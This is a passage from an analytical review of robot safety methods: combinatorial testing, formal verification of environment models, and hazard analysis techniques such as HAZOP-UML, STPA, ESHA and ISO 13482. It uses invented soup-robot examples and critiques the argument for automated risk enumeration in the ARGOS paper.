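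The medical figures matter most for home robots, since these were real products that worked on or near people. They come from 15 years of American recalls. But only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices contained enough information to count the conditions, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in the 2004 paper. A failure with five conditions is harder to reproduce and describe than one with a single condition, so the missing 233 may well include more of the complicated ones. The same goes for NIST's observation that nobody has found a seven-factor failure. It would be a hard thing to find. (The bias can also run the other way. In the browser and server reports, the researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a condition was necessary and counted it to be safe.)

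Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found that "Mandelbugs" involve more interacting factors than other bugs, including indirect factors outside the program's own inputs. Mandelbugs are faults with triggers so complex that they seem to come and go at random. Combinatorial tests can find them, but only if the indirect factors are present during the test.

### Does the result carry over to robots among people?

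One reason NIST's pattern may not hold for home robots is that it probably comes from how people write programs. Programs are full of instructions of the form "if the pressure is low and the volume is high, do this", and most check only a few conditions. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 such branching points in aircraft software and found that 74% depended on a single variable and over 99% on four or fewer. They suggest this as one possible reason why failures need so few factors. That explanation doesn't apply to a toddler or a slippery floor, and it doesn't obviously apply to a robot controlled by a neural network, where a single output can depend on thousands of inputs.

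Testing with covering arrays also relies on one test per combination being enough. This is reasonable for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. But a child who runs at the robot in one test may stand still in the next, so one harmless result is weak evidence that the combination is safe.

Testing also requires a way to recognise bad results. Testers call this the oracle problem, and Kuhn and colleagues consider it the most glaring difficulty of the method, even for ordinary software. A simulator can easily flag a collision, but it would probably not flag the robot in Macau that stopped behind a woman and frightened her.

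Many of a home's risk factors are continuous, such as distance and speed, so the tester has to sort their values into a few groups and assume that all values in a group are equally safe. But the right groups may depend on other factors. Half a metre from a child may be a safe distance for a robot that can brake hard, but not for one carrying soup. Kuhn and colleagues themselves warned in 2004 that the approach may work less well for real-time software and for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, and a home robot's software is both.

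The incidents reported so far look fairly simple. The soup accident in South Korea involved a child in the aisle and an uncovered hot bowl, and the one at Haidilao involved a dance routine and a table that was too close. Testing every pair of factors would have included both combinations, provided that someone had listed the right factors.

But today's accidents may be simple because today's robots have few protections. Each safeguard adds a condition that must be met before an accident can happen. If the bowl has a lid, someone is scalded only if the robot is jolted and the lid comes off. Kuhn and colleagues expect something similar in software, where the failures that remain after testing and use may involve more variables than those developers have already fixed. A safer robot could therefore require a higher $t$, and so many more tests.

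### Evidence from robots

*Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, by Timperley, Afzal and colleagues, is the closest test of NIST's pattern on robots. They studied 228 bugs that developers had fixed in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, model planes and other vehicles. The triggers were simpler than they had expected. Only 22 bugs depended on the surroundings, such as wind, and only 13 on events happening at the same time. More bugs, 81, appeared only under particular configuration settings.

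That is encouraging, but the count covers bugs in only one system, and Timperley and colleagues note that simple bugs may dominate it because they are easier to report and fix. They also didn't count how many factors it took to trigger each bug. One of their examples shows why order matters. If an operator armed a drone (readied its motors), armed it again by mistake and then disarmed it, the drone refused to arm afterwards. A standard sequence covering array would miss this bug because each of its tests contains every event only once.

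Later work on drones suggests that developers overlook some of the more complicated failures. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes SaFUZZ, a program that varies the flight modes, timing, surroundings and operator's actions in simulated drone flights. It exposed several failures that the drone's developers had not detected, and the researchers checked the results on real drones outdoors. If developers rarely test such combinations, that could partly explain the small number of environmental bugs in ArduPilot's records.

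Researchers who test machines around people have used combinatorial testing alongside other methods. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses covering arrays for the parts of a simulated traffic scene that have a few distinct values, and a separate search for continuous ones. It warns that a fault may depend on more than $t$ factors. For a robot that hands objects to a person, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015) pairs what the person does, such as turning away while the robot is sensing, with what the robot does, such as letting go or running out of time. This measures which pairs the tests have reached, but not whether covering pairs is enough to find the dangerous cases.

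Nobody appears to have counted how many factors combine when a service robot injures someone. A count like NIST's would need hundreds of accident reports that describe the people, the objects and the robot's commands in detail, and manufacturers hold most of that information.

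## What do Lasota and Seshia and their co-authors argue?

Chen and colleagues built ARGOS because they think experts cannot list all of a home robot's risk scenarios. They attribute the argument to two works: people are unpredictable, so the number of scenarios explodes, and a list that experts write before the robot goes into use and then leave unchanged is no longer enough. The first work is *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017), by two roboticists at MIT and one at NASA. The second is an article about proving that AI systems are correct, by three computer scientists who wrote it in 2016 and revised it as *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017). Chen and colleagues cite the longer version, published in 2022.

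Chen and colleagues cite the survey and the article twice, and the two passages don't quite match. In their introduction, they attribute the explosion of risk scenarios to messy homes combined with open-ended requests. They cite the survey for a "non-enumerable risk space" and the article for a conflict between an infinite operational domain and the limited capacity of manual verification. A page later, they attribute the explosion to unpredictable human behaviour and cite both works for the whole argument. Neither passage includes a quotation or a page number. The part about open-ended requests is probably Chen and colleagues' own, since the robots they name as examples, PaLM-E and SayCan, are dated 2023 in their references.

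### Lasota, Fong and Shah on harm

Lasota and colleagues start by defining safety. A robot can harm people through physical contact or stress, and safe interaction requires considering every way a person could be harmed. Lasota's doctoral thesis, *Robust Human Motion Prediction for Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), reuses these definitions and gives the example of a factory robot that works with a sharp cutting tool and stops whenever somebody gets too close. The robot never cuts anyone, but working next to it could be frightening, and such stress can damage a person's health.

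ISO's definition of harm arguably covers an illness caused by stress, even if the robot never touches anyone, as in Macau. But stress is harder to list than crushing because it depends on the person. Lasota's thesis collects studies in which personality, culture, experience with robots and pet ownership affected how people felt near a robot or how close they wanted it. In a six-week study in homelike rooms, people's preferred distance from the robot changed mostly during the first few sessions and then settled. In another study, body sensors detected stress that people had not reported in questionnaires.

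According to a later review of the field, the 2017 survey also found that a robot's speed, acceleration, distance and appearance influence each other's effects on people, which makes it difficult to write a guideline for any one of them. This is close to a combinatorial argument, but it concerns tuning a robot's behaviour and doesn't directly address whether experts can list hazards.

Lasota and colleagues also considered the industrial safety standards of the time too narrow for uses such as assisting elderly people. This is a reason to write other standards, but it doesn't follow that the procedure behind the standards fails. ISO had published a standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, in 2014.

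The survey's main subject is ways of keeping people safe, which its authors sort into four families. For a robot carrying soup, they might look like this:

| Family | Example for the soup robot |
|---|---|
| Control | Limit the speed, or stop the motors when the arm bumps into something |
| Motion planning | Choose a route that keeps away from the child |
| Prediction | Estimate where the child will be in two seconds and slow down early |
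| Psychological factors | Approach the table from where people can see the robot |

An earlier survey, *Safety Issues in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviews the sources of danger, the people most at risk and the injuries robots may cause. For the difficulty of listing hazards, it is a more natural first citation than a survey of remedies.

One passage in Lasota's thesis comes close to the claim about unpredictable people. People's movements vary from person to person and from one repetition to the next, and people change their minds about what to do and in what order, so even the best models cannot account for all the uncertainty they introduce. But Lasota concludes that a robot must be able to replan its movements quickly, and does not discuss hazard lists there.

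Most of Lasota's thesis is about predicting how people move. Lasota combined three prediction methods and tested them on recordings of people placing bolts in holes, walking around a mock car factory and imitating an astronaut's movements. The combination generally had a lower error than any one method alone for predictions up to a few seconds ahead. These were planned movements with known destinations, and Lasota warns that a predictor designed for a structured factory task would do badly on people walking down a corridor. Predictability is therefore a matter of degree. A parent setting the table is fairly easy to predict for the next second, unlike a toddler chasing a cat.

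### Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry on proof

Seshia and colleagues work in formal methods, the field that tries to prove mathematically that a system does what it should. A program called a verifier takes three inputs: a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and a property $\Phi$ (the Greek letter phi) that should always hold. It then answers whether

$$S \parallel E \models \Phi$$

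which means that $S$, running together with $E$, satisfies $\Phi$ whatever $E$ does within the limits of the model. If the answer is no, the verifier usually supplies a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks $\Phi$.

Their examples are cars. In the 2022 version, $S$ is a car with automatic emergency braking, including the camera, the neural network that recognises objects and the brake controller. $E$ contains the other vehicles, the pedestrians and the driver, and $\Phi$ is the property that the car keeps a safe distance from everything else.

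The same scheme fits the soup robot. With the invented figures for gentle braking, it moves at 0.6 m/s and needs one second and 30 cm to stop. Let $\Phi$ be "the robot never touches a person while it is moving". Suppose the robot starts braking as soon as somebody is $d$ metres away, and that this person moves at no more than $c$ metres per second. During the second of braking, the robot closes the gap by 0.3 m and the person by at most $c$ metres, so $\Phi$ holds if

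$$d > 0.3 + c$$

A robot that starts braking at 1.5 m therefore stops before anyone moving slower than 1.2 m/s can reach it. The person may come straight at it, zigzag or turn around halfway. One line of algebra covers all of these infinitely many paths, so an infinite number of scenarios does not by itself prevent analysis. The hard part is getting $E$ right, and Seshia and colleagues describe three reasons why.

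### When anything may happen

Engineers who don't know exactly what an environment will do can let $E$ include more behaviours than are really possible. This is called over-approximation, and it is cautious because a system that is safe under the larger set of behaviours is also safe under the real ones. It works for a device driver, the program that lets a computer use a printer or a disk.

Verification stops being useful in city traffic because the other cars could do so many things that an accident is always possible. The verifier reports many failures that would never happen in practice. The soup robot has the same problem. If $E$ puts no limit on the child's speed $c$, a child may arrive at 40 m/s, and no kitchen is big enough for the robot to brake in time, so only a robot that never moves can pass. Engineers can exclude such cases by setting a limit, but if they set it at 1.2 m/s,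 the proof doesn't cover a child who runs faster than that.

The 2022 version recommends mixing two kinds of model. Where there is good data, the engineers use probabilities, and where there isn't, they let the environment do anything. They can also put uncertainty about the probabilities themselves into the model. For example, suppose that records show a child in the kitchen during 20% to 40% of soup deliveries, but nobody knows which way the child will run. The model then uses the range for the child's presence and allows every direction. If the worst direction leads to a collision in one of every 1,000 deliveries with a child present, the probability per delivery is at most

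$$0.4\times 0.001 = 0.0004$$

At three deliveries a day, that is up to one collision about every two years, which is far too many if the robot is carrying hot soup. A designer can use this estimate, unlike the statement that "an accident is possible". But the estimate is only as accurate as the 40% figure, and a family with four children would exceed 40% within a week.

### Variables that nobody knows

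The second difficulty most resembles the problem of a missing risk factor. A device driver interacts with its environment only through a fixed set of signals. A car, by contrast, depends on sensors that capture its surroundings partially and with errors, and its makers don't know all the variables that matter. Seshia and colleagues go further in the 2017 version, writing that it may be impossible even to define all the variables precisely, let alone model all possible behaviours.

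This applies at least as well to a home, which has no lanes, signals or highway code. If $E$ has no variable for sharpness, verification would not detect that the rose can pop the balloon.

Their answer is "introspective environment modelling". The engineers stop trying to describe everything that could happen around the robot. They start from the robot itself and work out which assumptions $A$ about the environment would be enough to guarantee $\Phi$:

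$$\text{if } E \text{ satisfies } A,\ \text{then } S \parallel E \models \Phi$$

The assumptions should require as little of the environment as possible, so that they hold as often as possible. The robot must also be able to check them while it works, so that it can react when one fails and, ideally, explain the problem to a person.

For the soup robot, the inequality already gives such an assumption, that everyone nearby is more than $0.3+c$ metres away. The robot only has to measure distance and speed, not work out whether the child is chasing a cat, running from a sibling or falling over. The approach therefore doesn't need a list of causes, which could leave out some that nobody has thought of.

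In the inequality, $c$ must be the child's top speed during the next second, but the robot can only measure the child's current speed. If a child is standing still one metre away, the measured $c$ is zero and the assumption seems to hold comfortably. But if the child then accelerates towards the robot at 2 m/s², the two meet before the robot has stopped.

Seshia and colleagues anticipate this sort of problem and say that engineers may have to settle for a stronger assumption that is easier to check. One example is that nobody is within 1.5 m of the robot. That would protect this child, but it would be false for most of the evening in a busy kitchen, so the robot could do little work. Seshia and colleagues call the whole approach highly non-trivial and say that it has worked only in simple cases so far.

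The other limit is that $A$ protects people only from the harms $\Phi$ mentions. The robot can satisfy "never touches a person while it is moving" and still scald the child with soup. The designer has to add scalding to $\Phi$, then blocked doorways, then drain cleaner handed to a toddler, and is soon writing another list, this time of harms.

Such a list should be shorter than a list of scenarios, because there are fewer kinds of harm than ways for harm to happen. But nobody can be sure that it is complete either. If designers accept Lasota and colleagues' definition, $\Phi$ must also cover fear and stress, and it is hard to see how to write "the robot does not frighten anyone" in a form that a verifier can use.

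Seshia and colleagues recognise that $\Phi$ is difficult to write. For example, they cannot say precisely what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image. They instead specify the behaviour of the whole system, which for a car can be as simple as keeping a minimum distance from other objects. That rule does not suit a robot that has to come close to somebody to hand them a bowl, or touch a person to help them out of bed. In such cases, Lasota writes, the forces must stay below the thresholds for discomfort and injury, which differ from one body to another.

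### People as part of the environment

The third difficulty is modelling people, and on this point the 2022 version comes closest to what Chen and colleagues attribute to it. Models that experts write by hand do not adequately capture how varied and uncertain human behaviour is. Models learned from data are limited by the quality of the data and by which features the designers chose to record.

The authors propose to combine the two. Experts define a template for the model, a learning program fills it in from data before the system is used, and the system then updates it by observing and interacting with people. They mention experiments in which volunteers in driving simulators supplied data for models of human drivers. Their method still starts with expert knowledge, although this is the passage where they most criticize hand-written models.

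*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) uses recordings of human driving to test how well learned models cope with rare behaviour. Many robots use a learned model to draw a region that should contain a person's future path except with some small probability $\delta$. The paper claims that safety-critical uses need a $\delta$ below $10^{-8}$, or one in 100 million, but almost all earlier work had considered only values of 0.001 or more.

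If a robot relies on such a prediction 100 times a day, a person will leave the predicted region every ten days on average with $\delta = 0.001$. With $\delta = 10^{-8}$, this happens about once in 2,700 years for one robot, or once every 100 days somewhere in a fleet of 10,000. Most of these errors would be harmless, because the person steps away from the robot or the robot stops in time.

On the driving data, the learned models often got the probability of rare events wrong by several orders of magnitude. More data would help only up to a point, because some of the models assume the wrong kind of distribution. Learning accurate bounds can also take an infeasible amount of data for events with a probability of $10^{-8}$, which occur on average once in 100 million observations.

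This is a problem for the learning step in Seshia and colleagues' answer, and it is presumably worse in homes, where children move more freely than cars do on a road. But a home robot moving at walking pace can usually stop within a metre, so it doesn't have to predict people's movements as far ahead as a car does.

### The very large number in the 2022 version

The article also contains a number that dwarfs the 244 million combinations of the invented home. A colour image of $1000\times600$ pixels has three values per pixel, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible images is

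$$256^{1000\times 600\times 3}$$

This is the number of different inputs that the car's neural network could in principle receive. It has about 4.3 million digits, and a camera takes many images per second. This resembles the combinatorial explosion that Chen and colleagues describe, but it has nothing to do with unpredictable people.

Nearly all of these images are coloured noise that no camera will ever record. The authors therefore suggest searching a much smaller "semantic feature space", which describes the scene by features such as the colour of the cars or the time of day. Describing a home by twelve risk factors is the same approach. A smaller space makes the search manageable, but somebody still has to choose the features, so the second difficulty returns.

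Seshia and colleagues concluded in 2022 that there will always be environments in which nobody can prove that an AI system behaves correctly. They want such systems to detect and handle problems during operation, for instance by switching to a simpler, verified backup.

The article doesn't discuss HARA, household robots or lists of hazards, and it doesn't describe manual work as the bottleneck. Formal verification already relies on automatic proof search, and the three difficulties remain no matter how fast the computer is. Chen and colleagues' claim that the limits of manual verification create a need for automation is therefore their own reading.

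### Does the combined argument work?

Neither work contains the full argument in the form that ARGOS needs. It can be put together from both, with a few added steps:

1. A robot's makers must consider every way in which it could harm someone.
2. Whether a task causes harm depends on the people, objects and surroundings, and on what the people do.
3. Before a home robot goes into use, nobody knows all the variables that matter or can predict everything that people will do.
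4. Experts who write a list in advance can only describe scenarios in terms of variables they know.
5. Therefore, nobody can show that the list contains every harmful scenario.
6. A list that nobody can show to be complete is insufficient.
7. Therefore, static expert enumeration is insufficient, and robot makers need automated ways to find risks.

The first premise comes from Lasota and colleagues. The third applies to homes what Seshia and colleagues write about cars, together with Lasota's remark about models of people. Steps 6 and 7 come from Chen and colleagues, who state the conclusion but not the sixth premise. The combinatorial explosion isn't among the steps because the argument doesn't need it. Even a home with only five known risk factors might have a sixth that nobody has noticed.

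Steps 1 to 5 hold up well. Step 5 is about lists detailed enough to act on. A list with the single row "the robot hurts somebody" is complete, but no designer could use it to choose a lid or a braking rule. The argument also doesn't rule out a list that happens to contain everything that will ever go wrong in a particular home. It shows only that nobody could know in advance that the list was complete.

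Step 6 is much more doubtful. ISO's procedure aims at a tolerable risk, which depends more on how probable and severe the missing scenarios are than on how many are missing. If experts overlook 1,000 scenarios that each occur once in a billion years of robot use, the total is one event in a million years. If they overlook uncovered soup and it scalds somebody once in ten years of use, that single omission is 100,000 times worse in frequency alone, so a short list that includes the soup can protect people better than a very long one that omits it.

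Taken strictly, step 6 would also rule out every other method. Seshia and colleagues accept that some environments will always lack a guarantee, but still think verification is worth doing. Expert analysis is also worth doing even when it is incomplete, because experts can recommend a lid for hot soup without knowing everything else that might happen in a restaurant.

A better objection is to the word "static". If experts added a row to the list after each accident, they would gradually close some of the gaps, although this would not help the first victim of each new scenario. That is a reason to keep updating the list, which the experts can do.

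The move to automation in step 7 doesn't follow either. The third premise is that nobody knows all the variables, and this applies to programs too. Chen and colleagues write that their program can produce an "unbounded number" of interaction risks without further human involvement, but an unbounded list can still have gaps, just as the infinite list of even numbers leaves out every odd number.

Computers may face a further limit that doesn't apply to experts' lists. According to the 2022 version, no program can decide in every case whether a system that mixes continuous movement with sudden switches, such as a robot that is driving one moment and braking the next, can reach a given dangerous state. This is a mathematical result, so faster hardware won't change it, but a program may still settle many individual cases.

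ARGOS also depends on the experts it is meant to relieve, because they wrote the rules it uses, such as the rule that a rose has thorns. A language model is trained on far more text than any panel of experts has read, and could well suggest a variable that they forgot. Lasota's and Seshia's work doesn't show whether it would do so often enough to matter, which would have to be tested in experiments. Chen and colleagues describe ARGOS as an assistant for experts and do not want it to replace them.

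## How far do expert methods of hazard analysis get?

Safety analysts list single departures from a plan, unsafe commands, or things the robot could run into, and each entry stands for a whole family of scenarios. This spares them from writing out every combination of risk factors, which would take one expert more than two thousand years for the twelve factors in the invented home. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) explains that nobody can guarantee a complete list of hazardous events, because a system's working life and surroundings have no fixed bounds. Analysts therefore try to cover every logical type of hazard, and rely on knowledge and intuition to think of the individual cases.

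### HAZOP-UML: one deviation at a time

Chemical plants and other process industries have used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) for decades. A team combines a parameter of the plant with a guide word to describe a possible deviation. For example, "temperature" and "more" mean that the temperature is too high, and "flow" and "reverse" mean that the product flows backwards through the pipe. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would protect people.

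A robot has no obvious equivalent of temperature or flow, so *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) takes the parameters from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a notation engineers use to describe a system before they build it. The paper's main example is MIRAS, a motorised walking frame that helps frail people in care centres stand up, walk and sit down.

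The analyst starts by describing how people use the robot. Each use has conditions that must hold before, during or after it. Standing up, for instance, has nine. The robot must be in front of the seated patient, the battery must have enough charge to lift the patient and sit them down again, and the patient must hold both handles throughout. A sequence diagram then shows, in order, the messages between person and robot, which can be spoken commands, button presses or pushes on the handles. A third diagram shows the robot's modes and what switches it from one to another.

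The analyst applies guide words to every element of these diagrams. There are six for conditions, so standing up alone has $9\times 6=54$ possible deviations. These two rows, shortened from Guiochet's table, concern the condition that the battery has enough charge:

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect on the task | Effect on the patient | Possible causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The charge is too low, but the robot starts lifting | The robot stops partway | Loses balance or falls | Hardware or software failure, or an error in the specification | Work out the worst-case power use beforehand, and rely on the lowest estimate of the charge |
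| Other than | The charge is high enough, but the robot registers it as too low | The robot refuses to lift | Is confused | The same | None |

The first row leads to the hazard "fall of the patient due to imbalance caused by the robot", with the remark that the patient would most likely drop back onto the seat. The second row has a severity of "none", which seems optimistic because a confused patient who urgently needs the toilet may try to stand up alone.

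"More" applies to quantities in the messages. The patient starts the lift by pushing on the handles, so in one possible deviation the robot registers a harder push than the patient gave and lifts too fast.

Each new condition adds about six deviations to the table and each new message adds at most 29, whereas a new risk factor with five values multiplies the number of scenarios by five. The guide words can also reveal dangers in a robot that works perfectly. For example, one guide word covers a message that goes to the wrong recipient, which for a home robot includes giving drain cleaner to a toddler.

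### Three robots and 65 hazards

Guiochet reports three projects. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI both involved a mobile robot with an arm that works among people in factories. The figures below add up the deviations from the conditions and the messages:

| Project | Conditions | Messages | Deviations examined | Deviations given a concrete meaning | Deviations with a recommendation | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
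| PHRIENDS | 39 | 91 | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| MIRAS | 45 | 52 | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| SAPHARI | 54 | 122 | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

In each project, a single analyst did most of the work in less than half a month, and experts then checked the results. Guiochet concludes that no combinatorial explosion happened. For MIRAS, the analyst also examined 215 deviations in the diagram of the robot's modes. Of these, 161 led to a recommendation, but none revealed a new hazard.

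The hazards are few because they are broad. In MIRAS, 98 entries lead to the one hazard of a fall that the robot causes.

The analysts' judgement seems to matter a lot. The PHRIENDS analyst found a concrete meaning for 45% of the deviations and the SAPHARI analyst for only 6%, although Guiochet describes the projects as nearly equal in complexity. The robots and diagrams were different, so the gap doesn't prove that the analysts would have disagreed about the same robot.

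The method avoids the combinatorial explosion by considering one deviation at a time. The 1,694 deviations in PHRIENDS form about 1.4 million pairs, and one person spending a minute on each would need 13 years of full-time work. In the software studies that NIST collected, only 17% to 68% of failures had a single trigger, so examining deviations singly could miss a good deal. An experienced analyst will think of some combinations anyway, but the guide words cover only single deviations.

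The diagrams also leave out the surroundings. Guiochet admits that the same task may have different deviations and consequences in bright light than in dim light, and calls this an open issue. Repeating the 993 MIRAS deviations for each combination of five light levels and five kinds of floor would give 24,825 deviations.

He also notes that the method ignores ordinary machine hazards such as electrocution, that turning the rows into a useful list of hazards takes considerable expertise, and that no single technique finds every hazard. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* adds that the method is demanding in practice because it requires drawing UML diagrams.

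The guide words can't uncover hazards involving anything the diagrams leave out. The PHRIENDS analyst skipped the guide words about wrong recipients because the diagrams showed only one robot and one person. A manufacturer that drew the same simple diagram for a home robot would miss the scenario of the toddler with the drain cleaner.

### STPA: when is a command unsafe?

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the losses that analysts want to prevent. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) sets out the four steps from the method's handbook. The analysts define the losses, diagram who controls what and what feedback they get, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could come about. Losses can include property damage and pollution as well as injuries, so STPA can cover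 injury to a family cat, which ISO's definition of harm leaves out.

STPA assumes that accidents can happen even when every part works. In the ARGOS scenario, for example, the soup spills even though the robot detects the child, the software sends a stop command and the brakes work.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Here they are for the soup robot's command to brake:

| What goes wrong | Example |
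|---|---|
| The command is missing | A child steps in front of the robot, and it keeps going |
| The command is itself dangerous | The robot brakes hard beside a child while carrying an open bowl of hot soup |
| The timing is wrong | The robot starts to brake when the child is already too close |
| The duration is wrong | The robot releases the brake while the child is still in the way |

The first two rows conflict. Whether braking is safe depends on how hot the soup is, whether the bowl has a lid and where the child is. The handbook accordingly defines a control action as unsafe "in a particular context".

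The number of these contexts also multiplies quickly. Five features with five values each make 3,125 contexts, and asking about all four ways a command can be unsafe in each context makes 12,500 questions about one command. With all twelve factors of the invented home, there are nearly a billion questions. Experts avoid this by naming only the features that matter. "Hot, uncovered and near a person" covers every room and every kind of lighting, if the expert has picked the right features.

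*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a prototype care robot with two arms. MammoBot holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray, which staff can't do themselves because of the radiation. The team worked with radiographers, radiologists and a spinal injuries charity to divide the examination into eight steps, from starting the robot to releasing the patient. They also wrote requirements, for instance that the robot must respond to the radiographer in under a second and hold the patient's posture to within 5 mm.

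They then used STPA together with SHARD, a method related to HAZOP that has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. Many of the hazards they found came from actions at the wrong moment or from people misreading what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. The team used these hazards to write requirements that make safety depend less on everyone's timing.

Such a hazard can arise in the release step at the end, when the arms become less rigid so that the patient can move. In the original workflow, the robot first had to check that no more images were needed. An analyst who asks when "release" would be unsafe can see that this check isn't enough, because the carer who should take the patient's weight may still be across the room.

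A mammography room is much easier to analyse than a home because it has one task and one patient at a time, and a trained radiographer supervises. The patient is less prepared, since she meets the robot only once every three years.

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* uses a HAZOP variant to analyze what the robot does and STPA to analyze what people do. *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) also uses STPA to analyze users' mistakes, with a robot that assists with patient recovery. Guiochet is less convinced that STPA suits people, because it represents a user as a "controller", which he finds unclear for describing how a person and a robot interact.

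### What the robot meets outside its task

In 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory were helping ISO prepare a safety standard for personal care robots and wanted to find hazards for the standard's list. On paper, they designed a robot waiter for settings that included a restaurant and a home. It would take an order, fetch the drink from the bar and bring it to the customer. In six sessions between April and June, they applied the SHARD guide words to some of the robot's tasks.

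The guide words worked well for the robot's own parts. If the gripper holds a cup too loosely, the drink slips out, so the team suggested a separate pressure sensor. If the storage compartment fails to open, the arm could smash into its door and leave sharp pieces on the floor.

But the team's discussion kept drifting to the room around the robot. A robot that moves too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child, and the team couldn't judge how bad the failure was without knowing which. The guide words never prompted them to ask what else might be in the way. Their list included only the outside things that the task already involved, such as the bar and the customer. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that a neat set of guide words can look complete and give a manufacturer false confidence.

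Before the analysis, the analysts also excluded some hazards by assuming that there were no stairs, that drinks came in bottles or cups with lids, and that hot drinks needed no special handling. Assuming that cups have lids does not protect people from spills if the restaurant also serves soup in open bowls.

The team's answer was environmental survey hazard analysis (ESHA), which goes through the robot's surroundings before its tasks. It sorts everything the robot might meet into 15 categories. The examples in the last column are for a home:

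| Group | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, anything else | A wet floor, steam |
| Objects | Points, lines, surfaces, and solid objects that are fixed, movable or moving | A cable, a chair, a rolling ball |
| Agents | Automatic machines, other robots, animals, people | A robot vacuum cleaner, a cat, a toddler |

The scheme classifies objects by shape and movement because a list of names would never end. Anything with a shape must resemble a point, a line, a surface or a solid, so every object has a place in the scheme.

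At a workshop in September 2011, four people who had not developed the method spent less than two hours applying it to the same robot waiter. Their worksheet included hazards unrelated to serving drinks, such as liquid or broken glass on the floor, which could make the robot slip and fall, and a doorstep, which could make it fall onto somebody. The following year, two master's students used the method, one on a search and rescue robot and the other on a guide robot.

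Dogramadzi and colleagues call the workshop analysis effective, but the workshop is weak evidence of that. The participants needed the researchers' help to complete the survey and asked for better guidance, and the researchers already knew what kind of hazard their own first attempt had missed. One remedy on the worksheet was to keep small steps out of the environment. A café owner might be able to do that, but the maker of a home robot can't.

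Even with a complete set of categories, an analyst can miss things within each one. "People" is a single category, so the scheme doesn't prompt analysts to consider toddlers separately from adults. The worksheet also covers one thing at a time, so it can miss hazards that arise only when the robot brings two things together, such as the rose popping the balloon. An analyst could also go through all 105 pairs of the fifteen categories, but each category contains a great many things.

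### The list in ISO 13482

ISO 13482 is the safety standard closest to home robots. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers service robots in both personal and professional use. National standards bodies voted on this draft in late 2024. In June 2026, ISO's web page for the revision still showed a final draft awaiting approval, and its publication does not seem to have been announced since.

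The draft sorts hazards by source. After a general introduction, its main chapter has 14 headings, including batteries and other stored energy, the robot's shape, noise and extreme temperatures, motion, autonomous decisions, and navigation. Under most headings, the draft gives measures in ISO's usual order, from safer design to information for users, and then ways to check that the measures work. An annex lists the significant hazards.

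Not every hazard on the list applies to every robot. Even with the list, ISO requires the maker to assess the risks of the particular application, and the maker may need different protective measures as a result.

Some headings cover more than collisions and faults. "Mental stress" and "awareness of robots by humans" both fit the case of the woman in Macau who was startled by a robot standing behind her. The soup accident in South Korea falls under several headings, probably extreme temperatures, instability while carrying loads, and collisions. The standard leaves the maker to combine them.

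The second edition adds requirements for cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, expands the part on wearable robots, and no longer covers robots that carry people. It also excludes medical devices, toys, and cleaning robots that have their own standards. According to a footnote, makers should consider whether ISO's figures for how fast parts of the body approach a machine suit the people who will use the robot, especially children and the elderly. This approach speed is $c$ in the inequality for the soup robot.

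Humanoid robots such as NEO pose another problem because a robot that balances on two legs can fall over when the power goes off. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028. But the standard is for industrial robots, and the experts are defining its scope so that it doesn't overlap with ISO 13482.

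The 2014 list was still the official one twelve years later, so it is fair to call it "static". A manufacturer can update its own analysis much faster.

### What do expert teams miss?

The best test of these methods would be to give the same home robot to several independent teams and compare the hazards they find. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest is Guiochet's comparison of HAZOP-UML with a conventional hazard workshop that a safety analyst and robotics experts held on the MIRAS robot. The workshop participants identified six of the 16 hazards found with HAZOP-UML, and no others.

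The ten missing hazards were ordinary ones, including the robot shutting down while someone is using it, a patient falling without an alarm, and a collision with a person other than the patient. All are easy to understand once written down, so the workshop seems to have lacked a systematic way of going through the robot's uses, which a better expert method can supply.

The comparison has weaknesses. It involved one robot, and Guiochet was assessing a method he had developed. The 16 hazards also come from HAZOP-UML's own list, so any hazard that both approaches overlooked is missing.

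If two teams really did work independently, the overlap between their lists would give a rough estimate of what both had missed. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards, with $m$ on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1\times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten remain.

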